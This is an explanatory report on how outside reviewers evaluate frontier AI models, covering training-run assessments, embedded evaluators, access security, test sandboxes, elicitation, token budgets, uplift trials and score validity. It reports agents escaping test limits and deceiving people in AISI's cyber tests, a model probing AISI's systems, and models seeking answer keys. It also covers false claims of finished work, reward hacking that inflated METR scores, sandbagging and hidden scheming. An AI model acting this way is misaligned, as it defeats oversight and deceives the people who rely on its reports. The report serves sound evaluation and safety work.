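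- When researchers elsewhere find a better elicitation method, the capability tests need repeating even though the developer has changed nothing.

A developer that updates its filters every day can't commission a new red-team exercise for each update. Brundage and colleagues suggest automated monitoring for the parts of a system that change quickly, and deeper periodic reviews for those that change slowly, such as governance. The reviewer and developer should agree before release which changes an automated check can cover and which need retesting by people.

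Even a thorough test of the final version can miss a problem that was visible earlier in training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains how this could happen with scheming. A scheming model escapes detection if it chooses well when to scheme and testers can't follow its reasoning. Partway through training, such a model might reason openly about gaming the training process. Later training might then remove that reasoning from its output but leave the aim behind it. The final version would look harmless, but a checkpoint saved at the right moment would still show the reasoning.

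A training-run assessment looks for this kind of evidence. Apollo describes three forms:

- In a checkpoint evaluation, outsiders test saved versions of the model without seeing any training data. The developer can run the tests for them, but direct access lets the evaluators follow up on what they find.
- In a data inspection, outsiders examine the material and tasks used in training, to see whether the training itself rewarded the behaviour.
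- In a process review, outsiders read a record of what the developer saw go wrong during training and how it responded. If a developer adds nicer-looking examples every time it sees alarming reasoning, it may end up teaching the model to hide that reasoning.

These assessments can run alongside training, so they needn't delay a release, but they expose valuable secrets. Apollo groups these secrets by how easily they leak. Training data is mainly valuable in bulk, so a developer can keep it on its own machines and limit how much of it leaves. An algorithmic detail may fit in a sentence, and once an evaluator learns it, the developer has little protection beyond a confidentiality agreement. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with only the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

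The case for these assessments is still speculative. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and says that nobody has seen a schemer emerge in the wild, so nobody knows how to test for one properly. Apollo also plans to carry out such assessments itself. Checkpoint evaluations nevertheless seem worth trying now because they require little from the developer. They could also give evaluators more time by letting them write and debug their capability tests on an earlier checkpoint before the final version arrives.

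### Working inside the developer

Some evidence is hard to examine from outside. For example, a developer's monitoring depends on live systems that change constantly, and a copy built for remote evaluators may not match them. In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. The GovAI paper by Charnock and colleagues sets out seven questions that the evaluators and developer must settle.

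| Question | Options | GovAI paper's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; limits on what those agents can do; model alignment | At least these three |
| How do they gather information? | Systems; staff; documents | All three, with the same access as employees doing similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they meet agreed criteria; continuously | Continuously |
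| When does a review take place? | At the developer's discretion; on a schedule; after set events; unannounced | A constant presence, with extra investigations after incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all of these beforehand |
| What do evaluators publish? | Nothing; a statement that the review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
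| Who hears serious concerns? | Nobody in particular; a senior safety employee; an oversight body; a government body | The senior employee, then the board or a similar body, with government as a later backstop |

The hardest trade-off is how long evaluators should stay with the developer. A fixed period is easier to plan, but evaluators may run out of time, and the systems they checked may change soon after they leave. A permanent team avoids both problems but may become reluctant to criticise people it works beside every day. Charnock et al. suggest that the team's colleagues outside the developer should periodically review its findings. American nuclear regulators already accept this trade-off and station at least two resident inspectors at each plant.

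The two pilots in 2026 were much smaller than this. In March, METR sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to red-team part of the company's monitoring of its internal agents. The pilot revealed previously unknown weaknesses in that monitoring. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating agents that had broken into another company's systems during internal testing. They found gaps in the records of what the agents had done.

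The OpenAI team had planned to spend only two days on site. It could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. It had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. That analysis cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The Anthropic team made a single visit, and a follow-up was only tentatively planned.

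Neither pilot tested a safety claim about a model awaiting release. The GovAI paper is mainly about how developers use AI internally, and it considers remote access typically enough for testing a final version. Embedded evaluators could still help with a release decision, because a misuse safety case may assume that nobody will steal the model's weights and that staff will act on warnings, which a remote tester cannot check. Charnock and colleagues suggest that later assessments could test the protections around the weights. Since the pilots, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to giving an outside team ongoing access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised evaluators employee-like access.

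### What developers stand to lose

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about granting access. An evaluator in the office may overhear plans unrelated to the review, and one who works for several developers could carry know-how between them. With remote access, attackers could steal an evaluator's login details, or a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Even next-word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design.

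An honest review can also create legal risk for the developer. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI evaluator's records could be open to similar demands. As long as reviews are voluntary, a developer that agrees to one takes on a risk that its less open rivals avoid. This seems a good argument for making some reviews compulsory. Reviews also take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff, and evaluators embedded in one company have less time to test other models.

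In the GovAI paper, Charnock and colleagues recommend measures that other industries already use, such as company-owned laptops, escorts, checks on what leaves the building, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. A contract can also set out how each side will respond to a court's demand for documents. Charnock and colleagues don't think developers can avoid the risk of embarrassing findings, since finding problems is the purpose of the assessment.

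The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, mapped the security risks in more detail. It consulted 39 experts, including developers, evaluators and cybersecurity specialists, in a project that Google supported. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) presents the results as an Access–Risk Matrix, with kinds of access in the rows and kinds of risk in the columns. "High" means the access is a primary means of causing the harm, "medium" that it makes the harm meaningfully easier, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. In the excerpt below, a dash means there is no rating.

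| Access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access left open after the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading its internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing its internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |
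| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access, because an attacker could plant a lasting fault that affects everyone who uses the model later. Every kind of access carries some risk. Even someone who can only send queries may copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. Evaluation results are among the lower risks overall, but they could show an attacker where the safeguards are weak. Reviewers therefore need to protect their own notes and draft reports as well as the developer's files.

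The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats behind them are still theoretical. The matrix covers only the dangers of granting access, so a developer that used it alone could justify refusing almost any request. Each rating has to be weighed against what the reviewer would not learn without that access.

For each risk, Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual protections. They make developers responsible for the technical ones, and developers and evaluators jointly responsible for nearly all the others. They suggest guarding against theft with secure hardware that limits access to the weights, logging of each session, and a contractual duty to destroy data. To keep access from staying open after a review, they suggest login credentials that expire automatically, a checklist for ending the review, and a fixed end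 date in the contract. Controls on login credentials are a sensible place to start, because stolen or forgotten credentials can make every other risk worse.

Evaluators also need to keep some test questions hidden from developers, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. If the questions leaked into a later model's training data, a high score could reflect memory instead of ability. According to *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI has suggested guarantees that developers won't log its tests. This conflicts with RUSI's advice to log and review evaluators' sessions. As a compromise, the developer could record who connected, when, and how much data left its systems, without keeping the questions or answers.

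### Protecting the test environment

RUSI focuses on attackers and human mistakes and says little about harm the model itself causes. Reviewers have to plan for that harm too, as the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's July 2026 cyber tests show. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the tests compared seven models on two simulated networks. The actions began on 25 July, but AISI's security team didn't notice unusual data leaving its systems until 28 July. It then stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

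The agents got online through internet access that AISI had deliberately given them for downloading tools, not by breaking out of their sandbox, the sealed environment that separates a test from the evaluator's other systems. AISI had judged this access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. A set-up mistake also led some agents to believe they could not complete the task within its intended limits. That explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs with the correct instructions. Nobody had specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people.

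AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. Its general security monitoring eventually caught the activity, and an outside software maintainer spotted and rejected the malicious code. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result. Even if such behaviour proves rare, the incident is strong evidence that the test environment was not safe enough. OpenAI has also reported incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside evaluators' cyber tests with reduced safeguards.

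AISI announced that its staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It is adding finer network controls to its cyber tests and introducing live monitoring that can block actions outside the task. It also plans to design tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and to check that each task has a legitimate solution. On 1 October 2026, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

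Leaving the developer's filters on would make such tests safer, but the results could understate what the model can do. Reviewers who remove those filters therefore need their own protections. Before accepting a model with reduced safeguards, a reviewer should be able to tell the developer which networks the model can reach, who will watch the test, who can stop it, and whom they will notify if something goes wrong. Cutting off the internet completely can also lower the score, because a model without the tools it needs may fail a task that a real attacker could complete with its help. The reviewer can reduce that problem by keeping copies of the necessary tools inside the sandbox, and should report any remaining restrictions alongside the score.

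## Testing whether the model has a dangerous capability

Once reviewers have the right version of a model and a safe place to run it, they can begin testing. To test a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, they need to find the best performance a determined person could get from it. Trying to draw out that performance is called elicitation.

### Why testers remove the safeguards

Safeguards can hide most of what a model can do. When the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detect a cybersecurity request, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In its system card (a developer's published account of its tests) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills such as writing exploits. A reviewer who tested only Fable 5 on these tasks would mostly be measuring Opus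 4.8. Published scores can mislead in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, scores for the later Fable 5.2 were obtained with safeguards on unless otherwise noted.

A model's refusals also lower its score. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends keeping a "low-refusal" version for testing, and perhaps training it further in the capability being tested. The forum reasons that even attackers with few resources can often get past refusals, so the ordinary version's score understates what they could obtain.

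Even with its safeguards turned off, a model that has the capability may fail a test because of a badly worded prompt, a broken tool or too little time. The forum distinguishes these easily fixed problems from limitations that some attackers could overcome and from fundamental limits on the model's ability. Only fundamental limits support a general claim that the model lacks the capability, so the reviewer should read the records of failed attempts to see what went wrong.

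### Tasks, harness and tools

Reviewers should base the tasks on the threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. AISI uses two kinds of task for cybersecurity. Its narrow tasks each test one skill, such as working out how a program functions without its source code. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which the model must carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. A model could do well on the narrow tasks and still fail the range because it loses track of a long plan.

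Tasks also have to be hard enough that the model fails some of them, because a test can't measure how far a model's ability extends if the model solves everything. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that its narrow suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and that Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

The harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which a model carries out a task. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, a way of preserving the important details of a long session, so testing without it would have made the model look less capable. A harness that retries failed actions can also let a model finish a task that it never completes with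 a simpler harness.

OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its own coding agent. This is a sensible minimum, since users can get the same software. But the developer's harness may not be the strongest one for every task, and a reviewer who uses only that harness may repeat the developer's mistakes. Running a sample of tasks in a second harness would help reveal either problem.

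The tools should also match the threat model. The reviewer should provide those the attacker could obtain, as far as a safe test environment allows.

### How the budget changes the score

Every test also limits how much work the model can do. Evaluators usually set this limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI cites a test on AISI's cyber ranges in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million.

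A proportional gain of 59% would take a model from 10 steps of an attack to about 16. The same, equally capable model gets further because it has longer to explore, recover from mistakes and continue, so the lower score partly reflects the limit the evaluator set.

A score that is still rising when the test stops is a lower bound, because the model would probably complete more steps with more tokens. A reviewer can accurately report "16 steps with 100 million tokens in this harness", but not "the model cannot get past step 16".

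A test with too small a token budget can miss a dangerous capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step cyberattack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million could have concluded that no model was able to carry out the full attack. With 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and finished 22 steps on average, according to AISI's April 2026 report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

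Small token budgets are most misleading for long tasks. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the most relevant to serious harm. When the limit was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task that frontier models could complete with 80% reliability rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

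Larger token budgets also bring diminishing returns. In tests with Irregular, described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. If the ranges follow this pattern, raising the budget from 100 million to a billion tokens would add about as much as raising it from 10 million to 100 million. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, however, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI finds that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

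The reviewer should test the model at several token budgets and report the results at each one. If performance levels off well before the largest budget, more tokens alone probably won't change the result, although a better harness might. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by finding the point where extra compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks.

### Repeated attempts and the cost of success

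A model can fail a task once and solve it the next time, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that it lacks the capability. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of succeeding, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Small numbers of attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In AISI's May 2026 results, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. That difference alone could be chance. But the newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished that range, so a real improvement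 is more likely.

For an attacker who can keep trying, the expected cost per success may matter more than the success rate. Irregular proposed this measure, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A 100-million-token run on AISI's range cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, a model that succeeded once in 100 attempts would cost about $8,500 per success, well within the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice attacker.

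Measuring cost per success instead of success rate can also change which model looks more dangerous. A model that succeeds in 30% of runs at $85 each costs about $280 per success. One that succeeds in 2% of runs at $1 each costs $50 per success. An attacker with time to spare might prefer the second model.

Cost per success can also help evaluators choose a token budget. Each success is expensive if the budget is so small that nearly every attempt fails, but a budget that is too large means paying for long runs in which the model made a fatal mistake early on. AISI and Irregular found that cost per success fell and then rose as they increased the budget. The budget with the lowest cost per success is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but the hardest tasks may need a larger one.

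These figures leave out the attacker's own time and equipment, and the consequences of failure. On AISI's ranges, a model can set off security alerts without penalty. In a defended network, the first failed attempt might get the attacker noticed and locked out, so later attempts would not be independent of it. Cost per success is most informative where attackers can practise privately, such as when looking for flaws in software they have downloaded. If no attempt succeeds, the reviewer cannot calculate cost per success and should instead report the number of attempts and the amount spent.

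### Comparing the model with people

A score also needs a human baseline, because solving 40% of the tasks means little unless the reader knows how a beginner or an expert would do. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its narrow cyber tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for the strongest models.

The human baseline should give participants a fair chance to do well. The Frontier Model Forum suggests considering whether they could look things up, how much time they had, what incentives they had, and whether their expertise suited the risk. The model may look superhuman if it is compared with experts who did badly without internet access. If the threshold concerns novices, comparing the model with experts won't show how much it helps novices, as comparing novices with and without the model would.

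### Matching the test to the claim

A good setup for one purpose can be wrong for another. In May 2026 OpenAI published a table that matches three kinds of claim to the tests they need. Its main points are these:

| Claim | Suitable test | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do a type of task when testers draw out its strongest credible performance | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Harness and tools; guidance on elicitation; effort allowed; tokens, cost and time; why the setup is a credible stand-in for the claimed ability |
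| Comparison: one system does better than another under shared conditions | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with either a shared harness or a fixed set chosen beforehand | Tasks, tools, scoring, harness and budget; efficiency or cost; known limitations |
| Safeguard strength: the safeguards are sufficient against a relevant attack | The strongest credible attack by the kind of adversary named in the claim | Behaviour tested; safeguard configuration; attack strategy and harness; budget or effort allowed |

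The table helps a reviewer spot the common mistake of using a comparison to support an inability claim. AISI limits some of its narrow cyber tests to 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple harness so that it can compare models released years apart. It acknowledges that the resulting scores understate what current models can do. A developer could use such a score to compare models, but not as evidence that its own model is below a danger threshold.

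OpenAI's framework also leaves the evaluator to decide which attacker and which harness are credible. OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, but its advice would tend to raise the models' measured abilities, so the advice doesn't look self-serving.

### A recent cyber evaluation

AISI's July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is a good example of a comparison. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, against earlier closed models. It used 70 narrow tasks: 18 for technical people without security expertise, 25 at apprentice level, 19 at practitioner level and 8 at expert level. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On "The Last Ones", each model had 10 runs with up to 100 million tokens.

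On the narrow cyber tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, matched one from five months earlier. On the cyber range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that the closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the range.

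DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a narrow task, but AISI got past this with a few repeat attempts. AISI also checked whether its small budget had distorted the comparison. When it used its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, each open model still matched the same closed models.

The comparison is fairly strong evidence about the narrow tasks, but weaker evidence about long attacks, because AISI had few ranges. When a model stalled, AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a security skill or had failed to sustain a long plan. AISI also did little to tailor the harness to the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The result supports a claim about how far these models trail the frontier, but not a claim that either one lacks a particular ability.

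### Four kinds of evidence

Agent tasks like AISI's work well for testing cybersecurity capabilities because a computer can check whether an attack worked. In biology, much of the danger depends on what a person can do in a laboratory, so reviewers need other methods too.

| Method | What it measures | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Knowledge and short reasoning | Quick to run and easy to repeat | A right answer may not help anyone do the work |
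| Agent tasks | What the model can carry out with tools | Tests whole sequences of actions | Results depend on harness and budget; practice settings are often too easy |
| Expert probing | Whether advice is sound, practical and well judged | Can follow up on surprising answers | Depends on who the experts are and how they score |
| Controlled studies | Whether people do better with the model than without it | Measures the help people get in practice | Slow and expensive; participants may use the model badly |

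Question sets are most useful when a model does badly. A model that consistently scores below one already judged safe probably doesn't need a long study, unless it has a new kind of ability. High scores are harder to interpret, because they can't show on their own that a novice could do the work with the model's help. Developers had relied on such tests to rule out danger while models scored below experts, but current models no longer do. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities.

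Developers therefore depend more on expert probing. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, lists weaknesses that a multiple-choice test could easily miss. The model favoured complicated plans over practical ones and struggled to tell workable approaches from unworkable ones. Anthropic judged that the model fell below its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5, but called this judgement "much less clear" and believed that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

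Decisions about whether a model has a dangerous capability now rely heavily on expert judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, found that Anthropic's conclusion depended mostly on how the model failed in red-teaming by experts and non-experts. Expert probing is probably still the best quick way to test a model's strategic judgement, but a reviewer should ask for the experts' individual scores as well as the overall conclusion, and check whether the experts disagreed.

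### Measuring whether people do better

In controlled studies, uplift means the difference in performance between people who have the model and people who have only ordinary resources. A person's chance of causing harm depends only partly on how well they perform a task.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, with the models' safety filters off, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five standard laboratory tasks without human guidance. The staff who scored the results did not know which group each participant was in.

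The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, which had no AI models. The difference was not statistically significant, and so few people succeeded that we can infer little about the true effect. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate relative to the internet group's runs from about a quarter to 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

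Other results suggest a modest benefit. The share of participants who reached an intermediate step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't show that those models gave no help.

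The participants may also have gotten less help from the models than the models could give. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although pictures might have helped the models find mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Novices may need to see a physical technique, or may not know which details to ask about. A trial like this measures both the model's ability and the user's skill at getting help from it, which is likely to improve.

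Tests done on a computer can produce a very different result from the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study with 10 novices from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 from scientific or technical backgrounds. They worked on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Those with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The study had few participants. It also measured different skills from the laboratory trial, so the two results don't contradict each other. They suggest that a reviewer can't assume people who do well on computer tasks will also succeed in a laboratory.

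The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and a team of four spent more than a year on it. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR's article, by one of the trial's senior authors, suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check whether faster tests predict what people can do. This schedule seems more realistic than requiring a trial before every release. It is less suitable for open-weight models, because their developers can't withdraw them if a later trial finds a problem.

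### What would support "below the threshold"

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer can define a measurable threshold before it sees the results. Researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts write plans in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. Some had a pre-release model, some had only internet search, and some revised their first plan with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

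The team set two conditions for "material uplift" beforehand. The improvement had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise a plan. Only the radiological domain met both conditions. Amazon then added safeguards and trained the model further, and in a repeat test the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

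The study also distinguished the quality of the model's instructions from how much they helped. In biology, experts rated 19% of the model's samples as at least expert level, but the team found no material uplift. Nobody tried to carry out the plans, so the ratings are experts' predictions of what would work.

The conditions for material uplift are hard to meet. Under the rule, a model that greatly helped people start a plan but did little to improve an existing one would show no material uplift. Requiring statistical significance also favours the developer when a study is small, because a real effect may not reach significance. When a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the reviewer should check whether the study has ruled out a dangerous amount of uplift, not only whether it failed to prove any.

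Hong and colleagues' trial found no significant effect, but the upper end of their estimate was a 2.62-fold increase in success on a typical task. That result would support a claim that the tested models were below a developer's threshold if the threshold was a fivefold increase, but would leave the question open if it was a twofold increase.

Taken together, strong evidence that a model is below a threshold would meet these conditions:

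- The testers used a version without safeguards, and the few remaining refusals could not change the result.
- They used a harness and tools at least as good as the attacker in the threat model could obtain.
- The score stopped rising as they increased the budget, or they tested a larger budget than that attacker could afford.
- The upper end of the plausible range was below the threshold, with room for better techniques after release.
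- The score reflected real ability: the model had not cheated, seen the answers beforehand or deliberately done badly.

Frontier developers can no longer make some of these claims for cybersecurity. The safety-case template by Goemans and colleagues allows a developer to argue that its model scored no higher than an apprentice security professional, but Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level narrow tasks in April 2026. Reviewers of such a model should accept that it exceeds an apprentice-level threshold and concentrate on the safeguards.

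### Whether strong elicitation exaggerates the risk

Developers may object that these tests don't reflect typical users, who don't build a special harness, use 100 million tokens on one task or receive a model without safeguards. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study had free access to leading models and still struggled. If reviewers report only the best result from the most favourable setup, the public may think a typical user could achieve it.

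A capability score can be a poor estimate of risk, because someone able to cause harm might lack the materials or the motive. A large uplift in ability may also raise the final risk by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

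The objection is much weaker against using strong elicitation to check an inability claim. That claim is about what a motivated attacker could get from the model, and such a person won't behave like a typical user. Many individuals could afford the $85 that a run on AISI's range costs. Prices also tend to fall, and people share better techniques after a release. The safeguards have to be off during the test because an inability claim has to hold without them.

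Reviewers can still put too much effort into elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching elicitation to what relevant attackers could realistically achieve, and OpenAI warns that too large a budget can overstate a problem in safeguard tests. A reviewer can address both concerns by reporting results at both the budget of the attacker named in the claim and the highest budget tested. If the model crosses the threshold only at the higher budget, the developer can argue that the named attacker couldn't afford it, but should also say how soon falling prices might change that.

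## Checking that test results mean what they seem to mean

A score can be wrong even when the reviewer has chosen a good harness and a large enough budget. The model may refuse a task it could have done, or get the answer without doing the work. OpenAI advises outside evaluators to look through samples for such problems every time they run a test.

| Problem | Effect on a capability score | Signs in the records | Check |
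|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals counted as inability | Too low | The model declines the task | Count the refusals and repeat those tasks on a version that refuses less |
| Contamination: the model has seen the answers or can look them up | Too high | The model gives details of the solution before working them out | Use private or new tasks |
| Broken tasks | Usually too low, but too high if the answer is exposed | Every model fails, or the scorer rejects sound work | Confirm that each task has a legitimate solution |
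| Reward hacking: scoring by a shortcut | Too high | The model succeeds without the steps the task should need | Search the transcripts automatically, then have people review the suspicious ones |
| Sandbagging | Too low | The score drops when the model has a reason to do badly | Compare scores with and without such a reason |
| Evaluation awareness | Either way | The model remarks in its reasoning that this looks like a test | Measure how recognisable the test is and report that with the score |

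When a developer claims that a model lacks an ability, a test score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, which causes a false alarm. Developers benefit from any correction that lowers a high score, so a reviewer should want as much evidence for the correction as for the score itself.

### Refusals, contamination and broken tasks

Refusals are the easiest problem to measure. If a model solves 50 tasks out of 100, fails 30 and refuses 20, its score is 50%, but it might have scored anywhere from 50% to 70% without the refusals. A developer whose threshold is 60% can't tell from that result whether the model is capable of reaching it.

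According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, CAISI and AISI each received two versions of the model, one representative of the launch version and one that refused fewer cyber requests. CAISI's experts probed the launch version and switched to the other when it refused. This is practical, but it only catches open refusals. If the launch version had given a weaker answer without any sign of it, the experts would not have known to switch.

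Contamination is most likely with public tests, and web browsing increases the risk. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 looked for the answer key while taking BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult web-research questions. In a few cases where ordinary searching had failed, the model inferred that it was being tested, identified the test, and tried to get the answers. It succeeded twice and failed another 16 times. Two answers hardly affect a score out of 1,266, but they would greatly change the score on a suite of six or eight very hard tasks.

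A developer may also blame contamination for an inconveniently high score. The reviewer can settle this by writing new tasks of the same kind and checking whether the score falls.

OpenAI considers broken tasks common enough to treat as a standard risk. Files may be missing, the instructions may leave out something the scorer requires, or the answer may be in a folder the model can open. The model may not report the fault. Apollo Research tested models on a deliberately impossible programming task, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4.

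An impossible task can also provoke behaviour that has nothing to do with the ability under test. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task, which made it impossible to solve. While attempting it, GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI would have found the mistake by running a known solution through every task beforehand.

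### What METR's hours measure, and why they halved

Reward hacking can change a result by a factor of two or more. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

The hours describe the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

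1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest it uses estimates or times from quality checks.
2. It runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
3. It fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs.
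4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A 6-hour horizon means that METR expects the model to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 6 hours. That person is more like a new hire than someone who already knows the project. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

Before METR changes any scores, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff add others by hand, and several people review them. This process adds time to a complete evaluation, which typically takes at least one to two weeks.

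Six hours is the better estimate of what GPT-5.4 demonstrated, but it could understate what the model can do. METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure, even though the model might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had been closed. Thirteen hours is probably too high because it credits the model with work it never did. If a developer had set its threshold at eight hours, whether the model crossed it would depend on the scoring rule. The reviewer should then close the shortcuts and rerun the affected tasks.

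METR (2026) detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any public model it had tested in the same simple harness. Its estimate for the model depended almost entirely on how it scored the runs where it detected cheating.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
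| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate is far beyond the reliable range |

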